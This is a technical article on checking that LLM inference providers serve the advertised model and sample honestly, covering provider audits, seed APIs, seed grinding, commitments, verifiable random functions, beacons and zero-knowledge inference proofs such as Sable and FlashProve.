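In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues audited five services offering Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 tokens per service. They compared each service's scores with those of their own 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit copies. Groq, whose version of this model had failed the 2024 audit by Gao and colleagues, scored between the 16-bit copy and the copy with an 8-bit cache. SiliconFlow scored close to the 8-bit copy, as expected from its advertised format. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably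 explains much of their difference, so their scores are not evidence of a worse model.

Passing a check at temperature 0 provides little evidence about ordinary traffic. The temperature is part of the request, so a provider can recognise these checks and send everything else to a cheaper model. Even if the provider doesn't do this, the check leaves most of the sampling rule untested. Greedy decoding uses no random numbers and is unaffected by a wrong temperature or top-p setting on other requests. The check also misses changes in probability that leave the top token in place. For example, the coarse copy recommends A every time at temperature 0, as the honest service does.

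### Seeds in public APIs in late 2026

Checking ordinary traffic therefore depends on whether services accept or disclose seeds. OpenAI announced a seed option in November 2023 in *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023). It also began returning a "system fingerprint", a label that changes when the company alters its servers in ways that might affect the output. By late November 2026, OpenAI had marked both features as deprecated in *Create chat completion*, its reference page for the API that offers them. On that page, OpenAI promises only a "best effort" at repeatable results, and the API's responses do not include a seed. OpenAI recommends a newer API, Responses, for new projects. According to a reply in the developer forum thread *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)*, the seed option works only in the older API.

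Anthropic has restricted even the temperature-zero check. According to OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 ignore the temperature, top-p and top-k settings that customers send. Outsiders could not have replayed these models' responses anyway, because the weights are secret, but they have also lost a simple way to compare a service's responses with one another.

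Companies that serve open models provide more of what a verifier needs. Fireworks AI's *Create Chat Completion* includes a seed option and can return the tokens left after top-k and top-p filtering, which would let a verifier check those filters separately. Fireworks also offers a record, meant for training, of which experts a mixture-of-experts model used. If differences in expert selection caused the noise that hid small faults in Qwen3-30B-A3B, such a record might reduce it, but Karvonen and colleagues could not tell whether the noise came from the model's design or the serving software.

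Together AI's *Parameters* still lists the seed in November 2026, with the warning that determinism is best-effort and may not survive changes to the model or its servers. Cohere gives a similar warning about updates to its models. These companies present the seed as a convenience for debugging and repeatable tests. The seed entries of OpenAI, Together and Fireworks do not specify how the software turns the number into noise, which a verifier must know to replay a draw. A customer who sends the same seed twice and compares the answers tests only whether the service is consistent.

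Together AI comes closest to supporting checks after the fact. Its *Create chat completion* lists a seed among the fields of each returned answer. If the service fills in this field when the customer has not set a seed, the customer could save the seed and have the response replayed later. But any answer that follows from the disclosed seed would pass this check, including a recommendation of restaurant C that the provider got by trying eleven seeds.

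## Who should choose the random numbers?

The replay test of Karvonen and colleagues cannot detect a provider that tries many seeds and keeps the best one, a trick that cryptographers call grinding.

### How far grinding can shift a result

Suppose the provider that takes a commission from restaurant C tries up to ten seeds. It stops at the first seed that gives C, and otherwise uses the tenth. Each seed fails to give C with probability 0.91, so all ten fail with probability 0.91¹⁰, or 0.39. The service therefore recommends C with probability 0.61 instead of 0.09.

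Grinding through k independent seeds can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most k, however the provider selects among the candidate responses. Let S be any set of responses, such as those that recommend C, and let p be its probability under the stated distribution. The final response can belong to S only if at least one of the k candidates does, and the chance of that is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is kp.

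| Seeds tried | C, if the provider wants it | Upper bound for C | A, if the provider avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.665 |
| 2 | 0.172 | 0.180 | 0.442 |
| 5 | 0.376 | 0.450 | 0.130 |
| 10 | 0.611 | 0.900 | 0.017 |
| 20 | 0.848 | 1 | 0.0003 |

Suppression has no similar limit, as the last column shows. A provider trying to avoid A returns it only when all k seeds give A, which happens with probability 0.665ᵏ.

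The bound does stop the provider from forcing the model to write an answer of the provider's choice. If an answer has 100 tokens, each with probability one half, its total probability is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Even if the provider tries a million seeds, the chance that any of them produces that answer is below 10⁻²⁴. This protection depends on using one seed for the whole response. If the provider could pick a new seed for every token, ten tries per token would produce each desired token with probability 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, and the exact answer would appear 91% of the time.

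The computation required also limits k. Redrawing the first word takes little, but to select on a property of the finished answer, the provider may have to generate the whole answer for every seed.

### A seed from the client

The simplest remedy is for the customer to send a random seed with the prompt. Only one response is then correct, apart from near ties caused by numerical noise. The customer knows the seed was random because they generated it.

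However, the seed has to be fresh. If an application always sends 42, the provider can work out in advance which answer that seed produces for a common question, and adjust its hidden prompt until it gets the answer it wants.

Third parties have no reason to trust the customer either. With an open model, a customer could privately try a million seeds until one produced something outrageous, then send that seed to the service and publish the answer as typical. The grinding bound applies to the customer just as it does to the provider.

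### Flipping a coin at a distance

If neither side trusts the other, both can contribute to the random numbers. *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) poses the problem with a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss a coin to decide who gets the car. Bob does not want to call heads and then have to take Alice's word that he lost.

The standard solution uses a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A provider and a customer can agree on a seed this way:

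1. The provider picks a random 256-bit number s and sends its hash, which fixes s without revealing it.
2. The customer picks a random 256-bit number c and sends it.
3. The provider reveals s, and the customer checks it against the hash.
4. Both combine s and c bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. The result is the seed.

Every seed is equally likely as long as either the provider or the customer is honest. If the customer chooses c at random, this is true whatever s is, because the provider fixed s before seeing c. The same holds when the customer is dishonest and the provider is honest, because the customer chose c without knowing s.

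This guarantee assumes that both parties finish. The provider can compute the seed as soon as c arrives, and if it dislikes the result, it can claim the connection was lost. If the customer then starts again, the provider gets another try. In a fair coin toss, one restart raises a cheater's chance of winning from 1/2 to 3/4. Extra rounds of messages can shrink this advantage, but no protocol between two parties removes it. Reversing the roles doesn't help either, because the provider needs the seed to generate the answer and so always learns it before the customer has the answer.

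### Verifiable random functions

A verifiable random function (VRF) avoids the extra messages. *Verifiable Random Functions* (Micali, Rabin and Vadhan, 1999) adds a proof to each output of a pseudorandom function, the kind of keyed function that the secret watermarks use. The proof shows that the output is correct without making the outputs for other inputs predictable.

A VRF consists of three algorithms. Gen produces a secret key and a public key. Eval takes the secret key and an input x, and returns an output y with a proof. Vfy takes the public key, x, y and the proof, and accepts or rejects. Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling*, list the properties these algorithms must have:

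- **Correctness:** Vfy accepts every output and proof that Eval produces.
- **Uniqueness:** for any public key and any x, at most one y has a proof that Vfy accepts. This holds even if the owner of the key made it dishonestly.
- **Pseudorandomness:** an adversary may see the outputs for any inputs it likes. It then names a new input and receives either the true output or a random value. It can tell which it received with a probability only negligibly above one half.

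To use a VRF, the provider publishes its public key in advance and takes the customer's nonce and prompt as the input x. The output y is the seed. Because a VRF's output is unique, the provider has only one valid seed for each request. Many ordinary digital signatures don't guarantee this, because the signer can produce several valid signatures for one message and choose among them. The customer can't predict y without the secret key, so they can't try nonces offline until they find one that gives a seed they want.

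Yeoh and colleagues point out that publishing the public key fixes the whole function, so anyone who knows the secret key and can influence the input can compute many outputs and submit the best one. If the input x includes a timestamp that the provider sets to the microsecond, the provider can choose among 1,000 seeds every millisecond. A provider and a customer who collude can pick any nonce, so the proof gives outsiders no assurance. Even if the provider is honest, a customer can submit many inputs and show others only the best result.

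Carnemolla, Catalano and colleagues write in *On the (Un)biasability of Existing Verifiable Random Functions* that the original definition of a verifiable random function (VRF) does not guarantee fairness if someone generates the keys maliciously. Pseudorandomness covers only keys that Gen produced honestly, so a provider might construct a key that gives skewed outputs, each with a valid proof. Giunta and Stewart proposed a stronger notion, the unbiasable VRF, in 2024 to deal with this.

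### Public beacons

To convince outsiders, the randomness must come from a source that neither the provider nor the customer controls. A randomness beacon is a service that publishes a new value at regular intervals, which nobody should be able to predict. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes how the beacon project at NIST, the US standards institute, would use a beacon for audits. The auditor publishes a statement S, waits for a later beacon value R, and uses the hash of S and R together as the seed.

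For a language model, S could fix the prompt, the specification and a request number. Without the request number, everyone who asked the same question in the same interval would get the same random numbers.

A beacon does not prevent people from drawing several times. Someone can try ten seeds by registering ten requests that differ only in their numbers, waiting for R and presenting the one with the best answer. Outsiders can rule this out only if they can see every registered request. They also have to trust the beacon. Yeoh and colleagues object that beacons generally cannot prove a value is fresh if everyone who runs them is corrupt.

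Waiting for the next value also delays every answer. Delay matters less when an auditor uses random numbers to choose which parts of a finished computation to check. In one audit mode of Song's proof system, the server first sends the auditor a hash that fixes what it will prove. Only after storing the hash, the auditor releases an unpredictable seed that selects the checks. A server that knew the seed earlier could cheat only in the parts that wouldn't be checked.

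### Certifying that randomness is fresh

Yeoh and colleagues at JPMorganChase try to remove the need to trust the source of the random numbers. Their protocol, verifiable random sampling, uses a quantum computer to produce numbers that nobody could have prepared in advance.

Running a quantum circuit on n quantum bits and measuring the result gives a string of n ordinary bits. A randomly chosen circuit makes some strings more likely than others, but an ordinary computer needs a long time to work out which. A quantum computer that runs the circuit lands on the likely strings more often. The verifier measures this with the score

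2ⁿ × (average of p(z)) − 1,

where p(z) is the ideal probability of a returned string z. The score is about 0 for strings that someone made up without running or simulating the circuits, and about 1 for a perfect quantum computer. A high score before a tight deadline implies that at least some strings came from real quantum measurements.

The protocol has three parties: a client who sets the challenge, the owner of the quantum computer, and a verifier who uses the result.

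1. The client and the verifier can agree on an input and a context, such as a session number. The context also sets the earliest acceptable block of a blockchain, a public record that grows in timestamped blocks.
2. The client hashes the input and the context with the latest block, and derives a set of random circuits from the hash.
3. The owner of the quantum computer runs the circuits and posts the measured strings to the blockchain.
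4. The verifier checks that nobody posted an earlier response for the same input, that the circuits follow from the block, that the score is high enough and that the response arrived in time.
5. The verifier combines the strings with another random input, which the quantum computer's owner could not know when posting. The result is very close to uniformly random.

The check for earlier responses is meant to prevent grinding, in which a client runs several sessions at once and picks the best one. Because the random input comes late, the quantum computer's owner posts its response without knowing the final number.

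Checking the score takes a lot of computation because the verifier has to calculate the ideal probabilities on ordinary hardware. Yeoh and colleagues expect that checking could take less than one GPU-hour per run if the owner used enough quantum computers in parallel. Even at one GPU-hour, certifying a separate draw for each token of a 500-token answer would take 500 GPU-hours, and generation would have to pause for the blockchain at every token. One certified number could instead seed a whole answer, or serve as a beacon value for thousands of answers.

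A customer who sends a fresh nonce has little need for the protocol, because the numbers used for sampling do not have to come from a quantum source as long as nobody predicted or selected them. The protocol is more useful to outsiders who trust neither side. They still have to assume that the blockchain's operators are honest and that ordinary computers cannot find the likely strings quickly. The security analysis covers only a restricted class of attackers.

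### Two designs for language models

Solberg's Sable, which proves responses from open models, relies on the client's nonce. It computes the seed r as

r = SHA-256(label ‖ n ‖ C ‖ SHA-256(x) ‖ policy),

where ‖ joins the parts together and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The label is a fixed word, n is the client's 256-bit nonce, C is the commitment to the weights, and x is the prompt. The policy contains the temperature, the maximum length and the tokens that end a response. For the token at position t, Sable hashes r together with t and turns 30 bits of the result into the random number u.

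Anyone with these values can recompute every u. The server contributes no random number, but it could still grind for a favorable seed if it controlled another part of the hash input. The prompt x includes any system prompt the server adds. If the server could insert the current time or an extra space there after seeing the nonce, each variation would give a new seed. So would changing the policy's maximum length from 1,000 to 1,001 tokens. The client therefore has to know the system prompt and the policy before sending the nonce.

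In Song's FlashProve-Next, which is for closed models, the provider and the client both contribute to the random numbers. The provider generates a secret 256-bit sampling key and includes it in its public commitment to the model, so it can't switch keys between requests. The client sends a nonce of at least 128 bits, which prevents the provider from reusing an old response and its proof. The server adds its own 256-bit nonce for each attempt. A pseudorandom function uses the secret key to compute the random numbers from the two nonces and the token's position. This resembles a verifiable random function (VRF), except that the output stays secret along with the key. A zero-knowledge proof has to show that the provider used the committed key.

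The server's nonce makes grinding possible, meaning the provider can try one nonce after another until the first word of the response is the one it wants. It can do this because it knows the key and the client's nonce, and it returns its own nonce only when the response starts to stream. Song explicitly counts this among the small changes to sampling that the system does not cover, so a provider that takes commissions can still steer its answers.

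This gap would close if the server sent its nonce first and the client replied with its own, because the provider could then no longer choose its nonce to suit the result. This takes one more exchange per request. Song considered numbering the requests instead of using random server nonces, but rejected this because each client could tell from a visible counter how much traffic the service handles.

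### Why a provider may want the key to stay secret

Customers who can compute the random numbers used for sampling can learn about a closed model's probabilities. Suppose the model uses inverse-CDF sampling, with token A first in the order and token B second. If a customer knows that the random number was 0.70 and receives B, A's probability must be below 0.70, and the combined probability of A and B must be at least 0.70. Further answers to the same prompt can narrow these bounds.

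With a public formula like Sable's, the customer can try nonces offline until one gives a useful u. They can start with u near 0.5 and halve the remaining range with each query, which locates A's probability to within 0.001 after ten queries, whereas estimating it from the frequency of A with a standard error of 0.001 takes about 223,000 answers. This reveals nothing new about an open model, so Sable can use a public formula.

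Song gives the same reason for keeping the key secret. Anyone with a leaked key could use every known response to constrain the logits, and could predict future random numbers. The server's nonce also prevents customers from probing the logits by sending the same client nonce repeatedly. A leak would not help the provider cheat, because the provider already has the key. The secrecy protects the provider, but it also prevents customers from replaying a response themselves.

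### When the provider refuses to answer

Solberg notes that at temperatures above 0, a provider that cannot influence the seed could still refuse requests until a client's fresh nonce gives a favorable seed. A provider that accepted only seeds that produced restaurant C would refuse about ten requests for every one it answered. This tactic does not work at temperature 0, because the answer does not depend on the nonce.

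Solberg proposes two defences. Clients can count the refusals for each prompt, or they can send nonces only under a commitment that obliges the server to answer.

Counting refusals limits how far a provider can raise an outcome's probability. If the provider refuses a share f of requests, an outcome with probability p makes up at most p/(1 − f) of the answers. If it refuses 1% of requests, C's share can rise from 9% to at most 9.09%. But refusing 1% of requests can also eliminate any outcome with a probability of 1% or less, such as a rare answer that criticises the provider.

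Refusals also have to be counted by topic, because a provider that refuses only questions about one town can steer most of the answers about that town while keeping its overall refusal rate tiny. A count alone cannot distinguish deliberate refusals from failures caused by overloaded servers.

A client using Sable with an open model knows the seed of every refused request and can compute the answer it would have produced. If ordinary outages caused two refusals, the chance that both requests would have returned C is 0.09², or 0.8%. Customers of a closed model with a secret key can't make this check.

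Solberg's other defence needs a way to enforce the obligation. For instance, the client could send the prompt with a hash of the nonce, and the server could sign a promise to answer before the client reveals the nonce. A missing answer would then be a broken promise and not just an outage. But the server could claim that the nonce never arrived, so the client would have to reveal it somewhere public. These cryptographic steps can document a failure to answer, but penalising it would still require a contract or a regulator.

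Clients can more simply remove much of the provider's incentive to withhold answers by sending the same nonce when they retry. In Sable, the same nonce, prompt and policy give the same seed, so the provider can still withhold an answer but cannot replace it with one it prefers. This does not work in FlashProve-Next because the server draws a new nonce for every attempt. A provider that runs the sampler in isolated hardware may also be able to replace an answer if it can restart the program before releasing it.

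Hiding the random numbers until the provider has committed to its logits would not solve the problem either. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the client would have to release one number per token. At 50 milliseconds per exchange, this would add 25 seconds to a 500-token answer. The provider could also still stop generating as soon as it disliked the text.

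## Can a cryptographic proof cover the sampling step?

Once the provider cannot influence the seed, each prompt has one correct response, and a verifier who has the weights can find it by rerunning the model. A cryptographic proof lets people check the response without running the model. The provider does extra computation to produce a proof file, which a program then accepts or rejects using much less computation. Most such systems cover only the model's arithmetic or its most likely token, but Solberg's Sable also covers the random draw.

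### How a computation becomes a proof

The provider starts by committing to the weights and to the intermediate values it computed for the response. It encodes this data with an error-correcting code that doubles its length. The encoded versions of any two different sets of data differ in more than half of their positions, so a verifier who checks enough random positions will notice a change. The provider hashes the encoded data in groups, then repeatedly hashes those hashes together until only a few are left, and these are the commitment. The provider can later reveal any piece of the data, along with the hashes that link it to the commitment.

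Next, the provider turns each step of the model into equations between the committed values. The equations use a finite field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for a prime p, with arithmetic that wraps around at p as hours do on a clock. Sable's p is 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, or about 2.1 billion.

A language model computes too many values to check one at a time, but most of its work is long sums. The sumcheck protocol reduces a claim about a sum to a claim about the value of a polynomial at one random point. Suppose the provider has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. These are the values of the polynomial f(x, y) = 3 + 2x − y + 3xy when x and y are each 0 or 1.

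1. The provider adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the resulting formula, 5 + 7x. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 5 and 12, add up to 17.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 10. The formula gives 75, so the provider now has to show that f(10, 0) and f(10, 1) add up to 75.
3. The provider sends the formula for f(10, y), which is 23 + 29y. The verifier checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are 23 and 52, add up to 75.
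4. The verifier picks a random y, say 4. The formula gives 139, and the provider uses the commitment to show that f(10, 4) is 139.

A provider that claimed a total of 18 would have to send a false formula in step 1, such as 5 + 8x. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and Sable picks x at random from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so the false formula almost certainly gives a wrong value at x. The provider then has to justify that wrong value in the next step. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds.

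In practice the provider and the verifier exchange no messages. The software derives each random choice by hashing everything the provider has produced so far, which lets anyone check the finished proof later. A dishonest provider could grind here too, changing a false proof until the hash gives choices that favor it. Sable therefore requires solving a puzzle that takes about a billion hashes per attempt. With this puzzle included, Solberg puts the soundness error (the chance that a false statement passes) at 2⁻¹⁰³.

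### Lookup tables

Sums and products cannot directly express the exponentials in softmax. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLLM*, list such non-linear steps, along with the need to represent real numbers in a finite field, among the main sources of cost in these proofs. The usual remedy is a public table of inputs and outputs. The provider shows that every exponential it used is a row of the table, and one equation covers all of them:

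Σ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σ m(v)/(Z − v).

The left side runs over the looked-up pairs aᵢ, each packed into a single number. The right side runs over the table's rows v, where m(v) is the number of times the provider used row v. The software picks Z at random after the provider has committed to everything else. If a pair is not in the table, the left side has a term that nothing on the right matches, and the two sides almost certainly differ.

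Tables also enforce rounding. Suppose a step divides 1,000 by 16 and rounds to the nearest whole number, with halves going up. An answer passes only if 1,000 + 8 − 16 × answer is in a table of the whole numbers from 0 to 15. The correct answer, 63, gives 0, which is in the table. Answers of 62 and 64 give 16 and −16, which are not.

### Why the model has to use whole numbers

These equations require each step to have exactly one correct result. Floating-point sums can change with the order of addition, but integer sums do not. Sable therefore replaces the model with an integer version that stores weights in 8 bits and the main intermediate values in 24 bits, and it specifies how every value is rounded. This removes benign numerical noise, so all honest machines produce the same tokens from the same seed.

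The provider also has to use this integer version to serve customers, because a proof about one model doesn't cover text generated by another. Solberg wrote a serving engine for it. With one request at a time, the integer version generated text slightly faster than an ordinary 8-bit copy of the same model. With 32 requests at a time, it ran at 79% of the copy's speed.

Because arithmetic in the field wraps around at p, two numbers that differ by p count as equal, so an equation can hold there and still be false for ordinary whole numbers. Solberg had to show for each equation that its values stay too small for this to happen. During development, before one of these limits was in place, a random search found false values that satisfied the equations.

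The lookup equation has a similar weakness. If a provider uses the same false value p times, its terms add up to p/(Z − a), which is 0 in the field. A proof for 16,384 tokens makes about 720 billion lookups, more than 300 times p, so Sable splits them into groups of at most about a billion. The test suite corrupts each message of a proof in turn and checks that the verifier rejects the result. These tests are good evidence that the verifier catches known kinds of forgery, but they cannot rule out a missing limit that nobody has thought of.

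### What Sable proves

A Sable statement contains the commitment to the weights, the policy, the prompt, the response and the client's nonce. The proof shows that the integer version, run with the committed weights and the seed derived from the nonce, produces exactly that response from that prompt. As in replay, a single pass over the finished text yields the logits at every position.

The statement includes a stopping rule. A response must end with one of the stop tokens named in the policy or reach the maximum length, and no earlier token may be a stop token. Without this rule, the beginning of any correct response would also count as correct. A provider could cut "Restaurant C is cheap, but the food is poor" after the fourth word and still prove the shortened response correct.

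The verifier must get both the commitment and a hash of all the constants and lookup tables from someone other than the provider, because a provider that supplied its own table of exponentials could change the probabilities without changing the weights. If the provider adds hidden text to the prompt, the verifier rejects the proof because it covers a different prompt.

### The draw in whole numbers

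At temperature 0, the provider proves that no other token has a higher logit than the one it returned. Above 0, Sable uses inverse-CDF sampling with whole-number weights in place of probabilities. If token j has logit zⱼ and the highest logit is z*, its weight is

pⱼ = 4,096 × e^(−(z* − zⱼ)/T), rounded to the nearest whole number.

The software sums the weights, multiplies the total by u and rounds down. It then lays the weights end to end, as in ordinary inverse-CDF sampling, and returns the token whose interval contains the result.

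For the restaurant logits of 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1, the weights are as follows:

| Token | Weight | Stretch | Probability | Exact softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,096 | 0 to 4,095 | 0.66526 | 0.66524 |
| B | 1,507 | 4,096 to 5,602 | 0.24476 | 0.24473 |
| C | 554 | 5,603 to 6,156 | 0.08998 | 0.09003 |

The total is 6,157, so u = 0.70 gives 4,309 and the software returns B. The provider proves the weights with the table of exponentials, their sums with sumcheck, and the position of 4,309 with two range checks. To return C instead, the provider would have to prove that 4,309 − 5,603 is not negative. The difference, −1,294, wraps around to 2,130,705,139 in the field, and the range check rejects it because it accepts only numbers below about 1.07 billion.

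Solberg measured how much proving the sampling step adds for a 4,096-token text with 16 generated tokens. Compared with greedy decoding, sampling at temperature 1 added 304 lookups to about 108 billion and 0.08 mebibytes (MiB) to a proof of 134.8 MiB, with no measurable change in proving time. Nearly all the work goes into proving the logits, and a system that has done that can prove the draw with almost no extra computation.

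The integer rule differs from ordinary sampling for unlikely tokens. It rounds any weight below one half to 0, so the software never draws a token that is less than 1/8,192 as likely as the top one. Losing one such token has little effect, but if 10,000 tokens are each 1/10,000 as likely as the top token, together they should be drawn as often as the top token, and the integer rule removes them all. Sable's policy also has no setting for top-k or top-p, so a provider that advertises a top-p of 0.95 would need additional equations to prove it.

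### What a proof costs

Solberg ran all the tests on one RTX PRO 6000, a GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory. Each text was a prompt of random tokens followed by 16 greedily generated tokens. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B are open models with about 32 billion weights each, and Qwen3-30B-A3B is the mixture-of-experts model from the replay tests.

| Model | Tokens | Time to prove | Multiple of inference time | Proof size | Time to verify |
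|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 50 | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 41 | 346 MiB | 40 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | 121.8 s | 53 | 165 MiB | 27 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 16,384 | 668.7 s | 50 | 477 MiB | 56 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | 84.7 s | 17 | 106 MiB | 20 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16,384 | 265.7 s | 21 | 220 MiB | 30 s |

The multiples compare proving with running the same text through Solberg's own serving engine. They look low for Qwen3-30B-A3B because the engine runs that model slowly, generating a token in 201 milliseconds compared with 38 for Qwen3-32B. The multiple for Qwen2.5-32B is about 90 rather than 50 when compared with fast 8-bit serving in SGLang. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, a proof for Qwen2.5-32B costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens and 28 cents for 16,384.

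Real answers are longer than 16 tokens, but proving them would still take much longer than generating them. In a test with 32 simultaneous requests, each with a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token answer, the engine used about 2.4 seconds of GPU time per request. At 92.5 seconds per 4,096 tokens, proving each request would take about 104 seconds, or 43 times as long.

Memory also limits text length. A trial with a sequence of about 32,000 tokens ran out of GPU memory, so this hardware cannot handle long documents or agents' working histories.

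### How close is the integer version to the original?

A Sable proof is exact, but it proves the output of the integer version of the model. Solberg compared the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the 16-bit original and two ordinary 8-bit copies. He measured how often each version's top token matched the original's on Wikipedia text. He also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The last two columns give scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

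| Version | Same top token | Rise in perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | – | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| 8-bit floating-point | 95.5% | 0.7% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| 8-bit integer (SmoothQuant) | 93.9% | 1.6% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Sable's integer version | 86.3% | 8.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

Sable's integer version therefore departs further from the original model than the quantized copies that customers might complain about. Its benchmark losses are modest, but a provider that advertised the 16-bit model and served the integer version would not be sampling from its stated distribution, even if its proofs were valid. To avoid this mismatch, the specification has to name the integer version.

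Benchmark scores can also hide changes in behaviour. The integer version of Qwen3-32B scored 1.7 points below the original on GSM8K, and much of this loss came from a change in style. The integer version began 527 of 1,319 answers by thinking aloud, compared with 92 for the original, and answers in that style were wrong more often.

The lookup tables do not seem to cause the loss. When Solberg replaced the tabled softmax in Qwen2.5's attention with a precise one, accuracy did not improve. Wang (2026) likewise found in *NanoZK* that tables with 65,536 entries had almost no effect on the perplexity of several smaller models. In Qwen2.5, the 8-bit numbers that attention uses to compare tokens account for 37% of the gap. Storing them in 12 bits would recover that share, but Solberg estimates that proofs would take 30% longer at 4,096 tokens and 68% longer at 16,384.

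The integer version also has no defined output if certain intermediate values grow too large, and an honest provider then has to give up. This never happened in 3.45 million tokens of real text or in 160 sequences designed to provoke it, but someone who knows the weights could still search for an input that causes it. A provider might also claim that it happened as an excuse to refuse a request, but with an open model the customer can check the claim by running the integer version.

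### Why Sable suits only open weights

Each of Sable's proofs reveals some of the model's weights, because the proofs are not zero-knowledge. A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that its statement is true. Sable's verifier sees the stretched weight data at 153 random places in every column, with four numbers at each place. Because the code doubled the length of the data, half of the stretched data is enough to reconstruct all of it. A customer could collect that half from about 19,000 proofs, so a company that served a closed model this way would end up publishing the model's weights.

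The proofs also reveal intermediate values for every prompt they cover. A provider can save time by proving four 4,096-token texts together, which takes 253 seconds instead of 370, but it cannot combine different customers' requests without exposing each customer's prompts to the others. Solberg plans to solve this with a second, zero-knowledge proof that the verifier would accept the first. The second proof would also shrink the file, but only some of its components exist so far.

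If the model is open, an auditor can replay a response instead of checking a proof. The integer version leaves no numerical noise, so the auditor can require an exact match, without the tolerance that lets a provider favour one token in a near tie. Solberg's engine processes a 4,096-token prompt in 1.3 seconds on a GPU, while checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core. An auditor with the weights and a suitable GPU would do better to replay the response. The proof is useful to people who have neither, and to anyone who wants a record that strangers can check years later.

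### Systems that stop before the draw

zkLLM (2024), the starting point for proofs of large language models, proves the arithmetic that produces the logits but not the choice of a token. It took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights. Wang's NanoZK also stops at the logits. It proves each layer separately and links the proofs with hashes. Wang measured it only on parts of small models and projects about 14 minutes for the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights.

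*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves all the tokens of a response. It proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3, and verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. According to its code repository, *DeepProve* covers every step up to the "next-token argmax", the token with the highest score. A provider could therefore use it to prove a greedy response but not one sampled at random.

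Anthropic's FlashProve covers a much larger model. Solberg's comparison of the two systems describes a test on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights that uses 16 billion of them for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way to catch a routing service that secretly swaps in a cheaper model, or an attacker who alters the tokens on their way to the customer. FlashProve also replaces the model with an integer version, whose top token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge and take up about 18.8 megabytes per request. Researchers have also proved the protocol's soundness in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, but their proof does not cover the program that runs the protocol.

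On one H100 GPU, FlashProve proves 24 texts of 1,024 tokens in 223 seconds. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method that shares the model's name, cites 58.8 seconds to prove a single text and about 21 seconds to verify it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times. Because the weights are hidden, one commitment covers at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million texts at 24 per batch, and making a new one takes 39 minutes.

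FlashProve does not check sampling. By default, a proof shows only that one token is the greedy continuation of the text before it. For the restaurant question, it could confirm that A has the highest score, but it would not show a customer who asked for temperature 1 and received B how the provider chose B. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard than greedy choice. Without the seed, any standard loose enough to accept an honest draw of C also accepts C from a provider that returns it every time. A provider can also cut a reply short, because the shortened version still passes as complete.

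| System | Models | Hides the weights | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | Yes | Logits |
| NanoZK | Parts of small GPT-2-style models | Yes | Logits |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, Gemma 3 | Yes | Greedy token |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Yes | Greedy token, or a looser check of each token |
| Sable | Qwen models, about 32 billion weights | No | Greedy token or random draw, and the stopping rule |

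No system in the table hides the weights and also proves the sampling step. Sable's figures suggest that the extra equations would add little overhead, but a provider of a closed model would also want to keep the random numbers secret. Song's FlashProve-Next attempts both for models served in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

*Maverick* describes a method that needs no cryptographic proof. The customer's computer sends only the matrix multiplications to the server and checks each result against stored random combinations of the weights. For Llama 4, whose weights take about 400 gigabytes, the customer stores 3.3 gigabytes, of which 1.2 hold the checking data and the scales of the quantized numbers, and 2.1 hold the table that turns tokens into the model's input numbers. The server does no extra work. The customer's computer does the rest of the computation, presumably including the sampling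 step, so the customer needs no proof of that part but also has none to show anyone else.

### What if the committed weights are not what they seem?

A proof that hides the weights shows that some set of weights, fixed by the commitment, turns the prompt into the response. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, July 2026) showed that a valid proof does not guarantee that a model of the stated size did the work. Customers may assume it does because the number and size of the model's layers are public.

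Researchers have found that a provider can choose the weights of a large model so that it always gives the same answers as a much smaller one. The provider commits to these weights, advertises the large model and answers customers with the small one. Its proofs are valid and what they prove is true, because the large model would have produced the same answers. But customers who pay for the large model get only the quality of the small one.

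Some descriptions of the technology encourage the mistake. Gong and colleagues quote a glossary from Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, that says a certificate of this kind includes the model's size. They also point out that comparing proofs cannot expose the attack, because the hollow model and a genuine one satisfy the same equations.

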